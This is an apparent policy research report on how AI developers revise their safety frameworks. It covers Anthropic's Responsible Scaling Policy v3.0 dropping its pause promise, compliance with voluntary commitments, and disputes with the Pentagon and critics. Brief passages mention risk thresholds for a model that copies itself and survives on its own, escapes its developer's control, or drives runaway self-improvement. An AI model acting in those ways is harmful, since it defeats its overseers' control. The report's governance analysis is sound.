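Stelling and colleagues concluded that some of these commitments had weakened without clear justification. In a post about the revision, Google DeepMind had described its capability definitions as "sharpened". By Zhu's strict reading, the post fully identified three of the seven strengthened commitments and none of the 17 loosened ones. Because the two studies used different methods and agree about this revision, it is one of the better-supported cases of unexplained weakening.

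### How far to trust the coding

Language models did most of the coding in Zhu's study. A system built on Anthropic's Claude first coded the records, and Zhu then adjudicated about a third of them individually and spot-checked the rest. More Claude models ran the reliability checks. No other person coded the texts independently, and Zhu both wrote the codebook and settled the disagreements. Claude models therefore helped code the policy of the company that makes them. The coding doesn't seem biased in Anthropic's favor, since 88% of the changes to its existing commitments were coded as loosened, but coders with no link to any developer would be more reassuring.

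The checks support the findings on direction better than those on silent changes. Two further Claude models recoded a sample of fifty records. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.92 against Zhu's codes for whether a commitment had been strengthened, weakened and so on, but only about 0.6 for how fully the developer had announced a change. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed records, the weakening share fell from 77% to 75% and the strict silent rate from 67% to 64%, but the lenient silent rate fell from 53% to 30% and could easily change again.

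Even with more careful coding, the study would cover only what developers publish, not what they do. It also compares only twelve pairs of versions from seven developers, and this is a very small sample because changes within one revision tend to share a cause. The data don't record what prompted each change, so we can't use the 75% to estimate how often criticism works or backfires.

### Promises that stay on paper

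A developer can leave an inconvenient promise in its framework and do little to keep it, which a comparison of texts would miss. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had acted on promises they couldn't rewrite themselves. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the US government in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. They gave a company a point only if its own published documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had met the indicator.

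The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45%.

Scores varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them received the points without making models that generate either. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The zeros may reflect secrecy as much as neglect, because secure storage of weights is expensive and companies have good reasons not to describe it in public.

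A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its word, so the company may still have kept it. The study also didn't measure what companies were doing before they signed, so it can't show that the commitments changed anything. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a general commitment to "advancing privacy". For a forecaster, a promise that stays in the text is weak evidence of what the company does, especially if outsiders can't check it.

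### What the law requires when a framework changes

Developers were revising their frameworks before any law required it. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy included a promise to update it regularly, and frameworks like it became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer of advanced AI that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, as Zhu explains. The law doesn't define "material modification". Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months. They must include a changelog with each update stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business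 days.

An assessment can end with no change, but a company that must review its framework every year will probably find something to edit, so some revisions are routine. Developers may also split their safety policies between documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the California and EU rules, has its own section on updates, approval and assessment, while OpenAI says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. OpenAI could perhaps meet much of its legal duty by revising the newer document without changing the older one.

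Revisions became more frequent after SB 53 took effect. The twelve developers averaged about 0.6 revisions a year each before 2026 and 1.3 a year in the first eight months of 2026. Much of the rise comes from Anthropic's run of five versions. Without Anthropic, the rate rose from 0.5 to 0.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The new duties don't seem to have made developers' accounts more complete. Zhu traced eight revisions that came with an account, three from before 2026 and five later. On the strict reading, 60% of material changes were silent in the first three and 67% in the later five. A developer can explain why and how it revised its framework without listing every commitment affected. Zhu proposes that the law require such a list, with the direction of each change.

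SB 53 could also encourage weaker promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that fears a fine has a reason to change "will" to "may" before it breaks a promise. The versions published so far don't show this happening on a large scale, since loosened commitments made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72% afterwards.

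## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. This is the best-documented change in any AI developer's safety reasoning, because both Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published their reasons. Outside critics had mostly wanted firmer limits, and Anthropic moved in the opposite direction.

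### How the promise loosened before 2026

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-3, for example, the safeguards on released models are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. If a model became dangerous enough to need the next level before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly open, because those levels were for models several generations away.

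GovAI traces an exception to the promise through the policy's versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, under version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

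Version 2.0 also made the tests less rigid. Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards. Under version 2.0, it would trigger only further testing. Anthropic also stopped using a list of fixed tests, because they went out of date and could miss new dangers. Instead, it had to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It admitted several lapses under version 1.0, including evaluations that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

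In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models that needed the level below. Its stated reason was that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Two months later it had its first ASL-3 model, so the old commitment would soon have required it to define the ASL-4 tests.

Anthropic published version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The new version narrowed the range of people the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing model weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic said the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the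 safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees.

One outside researcher objected within days that the exclusion might cover much of the technical staff, and that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. The timing also suggested that Anthropic might not have met the old standard when it found that the model needed ASL-3. Public information doesn't show whether it had. Karnofsky later wrote that some staff had understood the standard to cover such insiders, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

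All of these revisions kept the central promise. The first sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

| | Up to version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A general promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards | Delays promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
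| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic owed a written case that it had reduced the risks | One threshold, at the higher level; no such case owed |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
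| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks. GovAI found no explanation for this in the new policy.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the two remaining promises to delay, which apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at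 least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, because Anthropic wouldn't have a clear lead and its competitors wouldn't all be safe. Anthropic worries most about this situation, yet it now has the most freedom in it.

GovAI describes the change as a reversal of Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

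### The reasons Anthropic and Karnofsky gave

Anthropic said in its announcement that the old policy had partly worked. Needing to meet ASL-3 had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and other developers and lawmakers had followed its example. But Anthropic gave three reasons why the policy would fail at higher levels.

- **Ambiguous tests.** Models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a lengthy laboratory trial. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and uncertain results wouldn't do that.
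- **Politics.** Governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first, and safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
- **Requirements no company could meet alone.** The research institute RAND describes its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible", and thinks it would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky ranks the reasons differently. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the rewrite the next month. He takes "significant responsibility" for it. In his account, the political situation was no longer new by 2026, and the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws.

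The flaw Karnofsky describes most vividly is an incentive to misjudge risk. If Anthropic declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thought distant, near-impossible goals motivated staff less than ambitious ones they could reach.

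Events just before the rewrite make this account more plausible but less flattering to Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The rewrite removed that threshold two weeks later. Crossing it would have required a written case about the model's risks rather than a pause, and Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway. But Karnofsky also wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, so Anthropic may have dropped the promise not long before it would have had to keep it.

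Karnofsky has a personal interest in Anthropic's success because he is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. That is a reason to check his arguments, and he explained them in enough detail for others to do so.

### Would it help if one company paused alone?

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stopped, they would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

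This argument works only if a pause adds more risk elsewhere than it removes at Anthropic. That depends on how far behind the careless competitors are, how much of Anthropic's safety research would stop, and whether others would respond by slowing down. Karnofsky thinks that, while the evidence of danger is still ambiguous, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit rather than lead them to slow down. He adds that a proposal for all developers to stop competing is most credible when it comes from the one in the lead.

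However, Anthropic was arguably in the lead by the time of the rewrite. The argument about falling behind is weakest for a leader, who can pause for a while and still be ahead. Anthropic accepts this by promising to delay when it has a clear lead, though it decides for itself whether it has one.

Karnofsky doesn't rule out a pause, and he has written a private document on the circumstances that would justify one. The disagreement is therefore about whether to promise a pause in advance. A promise will sometimes force a company to pause when it shouldn't, but a company that is free to choose may find reasons not to pause when it should.

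A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a pause is right in a share $p$ of the cases where the old rule would require one. A company free to choose never pauses needlessly but misses a share $m$ of the pauses it should make. If wrongly continuing does $R$ times as much harm as wrongly pausing, the rule does less harm when

$$p\,m\,R > 1-p$$

If pausing is right 30% of the time and commercial pressure makes the company miss two-thirds of those cases, the rule is better when wrongly continuing is more than 3.5 times as harmful as wrongly pausing. Karnofsky in effect argues that $p$ is low and that a company full of safety-minded people will keep $m$ low. His critics think commercial pressure makes $m$ high, and $R$ could be very large because catastrophes are at stake. But the rule has this advantage only if the company would obey it. GovAI's researchers were less worried than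 others about losing the promise, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

GovAI also objected that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own argument called for. Anthropic later campaigned more. In June 2026 it called for a way to slow or pause AI development if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, but warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

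Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait six weeks or more before training its next model, so that it could first improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company's shares rose about 7%. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead describes a six-week delay to a release. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the use of one model inside the company.

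So a leading developer can slow down alone for a few weeks without obvious commercial harm. This is weak evidence about the effects of the pauses Karnofsky had in mind, which might last years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the industry to slow down.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

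Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. In a public exchange, a critic said the original policy left the conditions for a pause unclear. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy.

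Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a policy he considers unworkable. But he thinks a company that breaks a promise should answer for it. Mowshowitz, who collected many of these reactions, agrees, and credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act on it. Hardly anyone in that debate argued that Anthropic should pause merely because it had said it would.

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the apparent firmness of the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He thought the new policy was better, but said that he and many colleagues had presented the old commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this "merits criticism".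 He agreed that the old policy had helped with recruitment, but disputed the point about regulation because he had expected voluntary commitments to make similar laws more likely.

Other critics had never believed the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had any confidence in the policy. As far as he could recall, AI companies that promised to do something expensive for safety later had backed out every time "as soon as the bill comes due". He made one partial exception for DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis. His prediction about Anthropic proved right, but he was listing cases from memory, and people tend to remember broken promises better than kept ones.

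Anthropic replies that the policy was always a "living document". Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise it and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. He regards the original as a first version and regrets that people treated it as sacred. He also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

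This reply shows that Anthropic was allowed to revise the policy, but not that readers should have expected this revision. Readers could reasonably have foreseen new thresholds and better tests, since a company learns about those over time. The old exception applied when a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the rule without invoking that exception, and its introduction to the new policy says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

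Karnofsky considered waiting and using the exception when the time came. He decided against it because other developers would conclude from a last-minute change that they could scrap commitments as soon as those became inconvenient. He also thought two conflicting plans would confuse staff. Changing early was probably more honest, but it also meant that Anthropic never had to declare publicly that a competitor's recklessness had forced it to act.

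A promise that a company can revise still has some force if revising it hurts the company. Much of that harm comes from public anger. Karnofsky thinks the anger makes companies afraid to fix bad policies, while Mowshowitz thinks it was the only thing enforcing Anthropic's policy. Both may be right, because good and bad revisions provoke the same anger.

GovAI's two researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They compared three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the last, and valued the Risk Reports and the roadmap. But they feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency, and noted that Anthropic would still largely be evaluating itself. Chris Painter of METR also liked the reporting, but worried that without a point at which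 development has to stop, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

### Did the backlash change anything?

Almost all the public criticism of the decision came after it. Before February 2026, outsiders had complained about vague conditions for pausing, weaker insider security and low standards across the industry, but few had reason to defend the promise because Anthropic hadn't publicly proposed to drop it. By Thomas's account, Anthropic staff had discussed something like version 3.0 since January 2025 and could read similar drafts for at least three months. Karnofsky also collected private comments on previews. The drafting began too early to have been prompted by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon around the time of the release.

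Anthropic has revised the policy four times since:

| Version | Main changes | Bearing on the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | States that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it; redefines the AI research threshold | Answers the complaint about pausing without restoring the promise |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Gives outsiders a somewhat larger role in checking Anthropic's work |
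| 3.3 (26 May) | Redraws the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; refines when it reports on single models | No clear link |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Redefines the AI research threshold again; changes who sees the full Risk Reports and what redactions Anthropic must disclose | Mixed |

Anthropic published version 3.1 five weeks after the rewrite and credited "readers" with pointing out the two passages it clarified, which is direct evidence that they influenced the wording. But its response on pausing was symbolic. The new sentence changed no obligation, since Anthropic said it had always been free to pause. By version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, whereas in 2023 it had committed to pausing.

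Version 3.2 is closer to a partial concession. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to get an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and left out important information. Version 3.2 lets the trust ask for one at any time. GovAI had criticised the narrow conditions for review, but it hadn't proposed this change, and Anthropic already intended to move towards regular outside review.

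The repeated changes to the AI research threshold also affect Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, because those promises apply to "highly capable" models, which the threshold defines. In version 3.4, Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found hard to define. Anthropic could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research without triggering either promise.

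Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Anthropic has kept up the new reporting, and its long *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. In its October roadmap, Anthropic planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei described the measures he announced in November as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". For now, the delay is Anthropic's own decision, which it can reverse. The November announcement fits the view Mowshowitz expressed in April, that there was more hope in a company taking a stand when the time came than in its promising to take one later.

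### How the theories of commitment fare

Karnofsky helped invent the original approach and then led its replacement. He is a poor test of self-justification because he had never seen a unilateral pause as the policy's main purpose, so he could drop the promise without giving up a position he had defended. Habryka, who accuses other employees of misleading him, says Karnofsky's comments to him on this point were consistent. Karnofsky does admit other mistakes, such as expecting a single clear line between safe and dangerous models.

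Hubinger had more to lose. He now says people should put less faith in the original theory behind these policies, because it depended on regulation that hasn't come. He also maintains that his earlier remark described where the lines were and did not promise that they would never move. He might be saying this to protect his old position, or others might have misread him.

The sunk-cost explanation fits what happened better. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had spent years building and dropped ASL-4 requirements it had barely defined. However, Anthropic also knew it could achieve the safeguards it kept, so feasibility explains the pattern equally well.

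Anthropic's founders did not block the change. Amodei ran the company both when it made and when it withdrew the promise. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose any changes to the board. This fits the suggestion that leaders committed to building models will be flexible about safety promises that might stop them, but it is equally consistent with leaders weighing the arguments and finding Karnofsky's convincing. Anthropic would have published much the same document either way, so we can't tell from this case which happened.

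The case is also weak evidence about how often critics succeed. Critics have complained since February that Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, and nine months later Anthropic has not restored it. If we count this as one refusal in one episode, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 0% to 79%. The case is better evidence that a developer can withdraw its most prominent safety promise while the same founders remain in charge, and that an insider can spend a year preparing the change before the public has a chance to object.

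## When have AI developers given way to critics, and when have they not?

AI developers have given way to critics several times since 2018, usually within days or weeks. Successful critics mostly had support from people the company needed, such as its engineers, or from officials with legal power over it. Researchers who could only point out that a company was bending its own rules have mostly received an explanation rather than a change. But power over a company doesn't guarantee success. In 2026 the US government threatened Anthropic with severe penalties unless it dropped its last two limits on military use, and Anthropic refused.

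All of these disputes reached the news, so they are more useful for comparing how developers respond than for counting how often critics win.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Employees found out, and by early April 2018 more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned.

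The contract was small and good AI engineers were scarce, so the staff had considerable leverage. On 1 June, Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later, Pichai published AI principles that listed uses Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google didn't cancel the contract early and said it would keep working with the military in other areas. Still, the employees got most of what they wanted in about two months.

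The pledge seems to have affected at least one large decision. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, six years and eight months after publishing it. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles still mention international law and human rights but no longer rule out weapons. Ten months later, the Pentagon launched its AI platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

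No outsider had a right to enforce the pledge. The employees who had won it could still protest, but their position had weakened. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against its contract with the Israeli government. Competitors had also started selling to the military, so keeping the pledge meant leaving that business to them.

This episode counts as a concession if it is coded with a twelve-month window, but the concession had expired by 2025. A forecast that a developer will concede therefore needs a separate estimate of how long the concession will last.

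### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next.

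Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its military terms were already looser than its commercial terms. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had therefore won a partial concession before most of the public argument began.

Amodei explained the two remaining limits in emails to the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

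On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and anyone working with the department. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

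Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order |
| 27 August | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one |

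The March ruling changed little at the Pentagon, whose chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. In August, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security only days before calling it a threat. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". But the ruling didn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, MeriTalk reported.

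The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. Its majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that "overly constrained" models might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered staff in March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using them.

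Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it has not given up the two limits. This is the clearest case of a developer keeping a commitment under heavy pressure. It is also surprising, because Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its well-known general promise to pause on the same day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum.

The difference may be how much business each commitment would have cost Anthropic. A long pause would have stopped its main business, whereas the military limits mostly put its government sales at risk. Dropping those limits would also have hurt the company. Anthropic told the Pentagon that doing so "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and employees who had joined for that purpose might have left. Customers also noticed the refusal, and Claude afterwards reached the top of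 Apple's App Store charts for the first time.

### OpenAI's amended contract

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes", and the limits depended heavily on existing law and OpenAI's technical controls.

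*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes the backlash. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one OpenAI researcher wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it. Users appeared to be switching to Claude in protest. Outside critics accused OpenAI of undercutting a competitor that had taken a stand.

Altman defended the Pentagon agreement in a public question-and-answer session over the weekend but admitted that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). On Monday, 2 March, he told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed", and OpenAI published new contract language.

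OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes both the old and the new wording:

| | Agreement of 27 February | Language added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional use for domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Covered, so the Pentagon can't use purchased data for deliberate tracking |
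| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | No change |

The surveillance wording was a partial concession. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a significant improvement but noted that it didn't address autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could still argue that any surveillance was lawful or unintentional. OpenAI replied that its model ran only in the cloud, under OpenAI's own safety controls, and so couldn't power fully autonomous weapons.

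The evidence that criticism caused this change is unusually strong. On 28 February, OpenAI wrote that it was confident its existing terms made mass surveillance impossible, and it had no revision scheduled. It changed the terms two days later, and Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

It is harder to tell how long the concession lasted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cites sources who said that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revised agreement on 3 March. OpenAI has published excerpts of the contract. Employees and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read all of it, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have agreed.

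### OpenAI's former staff and its nonprofit

Two earlier concessions by OpenAI are easier to check. On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which made up most of some people's wealth. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on whether the leadership had been unaware of the clause.

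On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise the company and would not cancel their shares. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by removing the clause, which was damaging the trust of current employees, who could see that it might one day apply to them.

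This changed OpenAI's employment terms rather than its safety strategy, but it matters for safety because former employees are among the few people who know whether a developer follows its safety framework. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to restructure.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business in exchange for shares. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and in April 2025 a group of former employees, academics and campaigners asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. These officials oversee charities in their states and could have challenged the restructuring in court.

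On 5 May 2025, about four months after announcing the plan, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the two attorneys general. This is OpenAI's own account, but the officials' legal powers make it believable. The campaigners probably mattered mainly because they gave those officials arguments and public support.

OpenAI's concession was again partial. Critics had also wanted to keep the limits on investors' profits, and OpenAI removed those. But what it did concede has lasted. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 under conditions agreed with the attorneys general, and the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors. Unlike Google's employees, these critics had won something that public officials could enforce.

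### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

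Anthropic at first defended its draft AI safety bill as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Safety advocates were angry, partly because many of them had regarded Anthropic as an ally. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make a dangerous model even harder to stop, and that passing it might prevent stronger laws later.

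Critics had three main objections, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, describes in more detail:

- The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.
- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one.
- Developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, who would need no licence. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

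Critics compared Anthropic's leaked draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in July. This gave them some leverage, since Congress already had a stronger alternative and Anthropic's influence in Washington depended partly on its reputation for taking safety seriously. By 20 October, Anthropic was "on the defensive", according to the subheading of *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

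Anthropic responded within four days. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, promised to revise the language on state laws, which he said should leave states an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He committed to less on the other disputed points, saying it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm, which came from California law, and inviting more discussion of the rules for blocking a model.

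Cimino had compared blocking a model with emergency action on workplace hazards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also objected to Anthropic offering such a weak bill as a starting point for negotiations.

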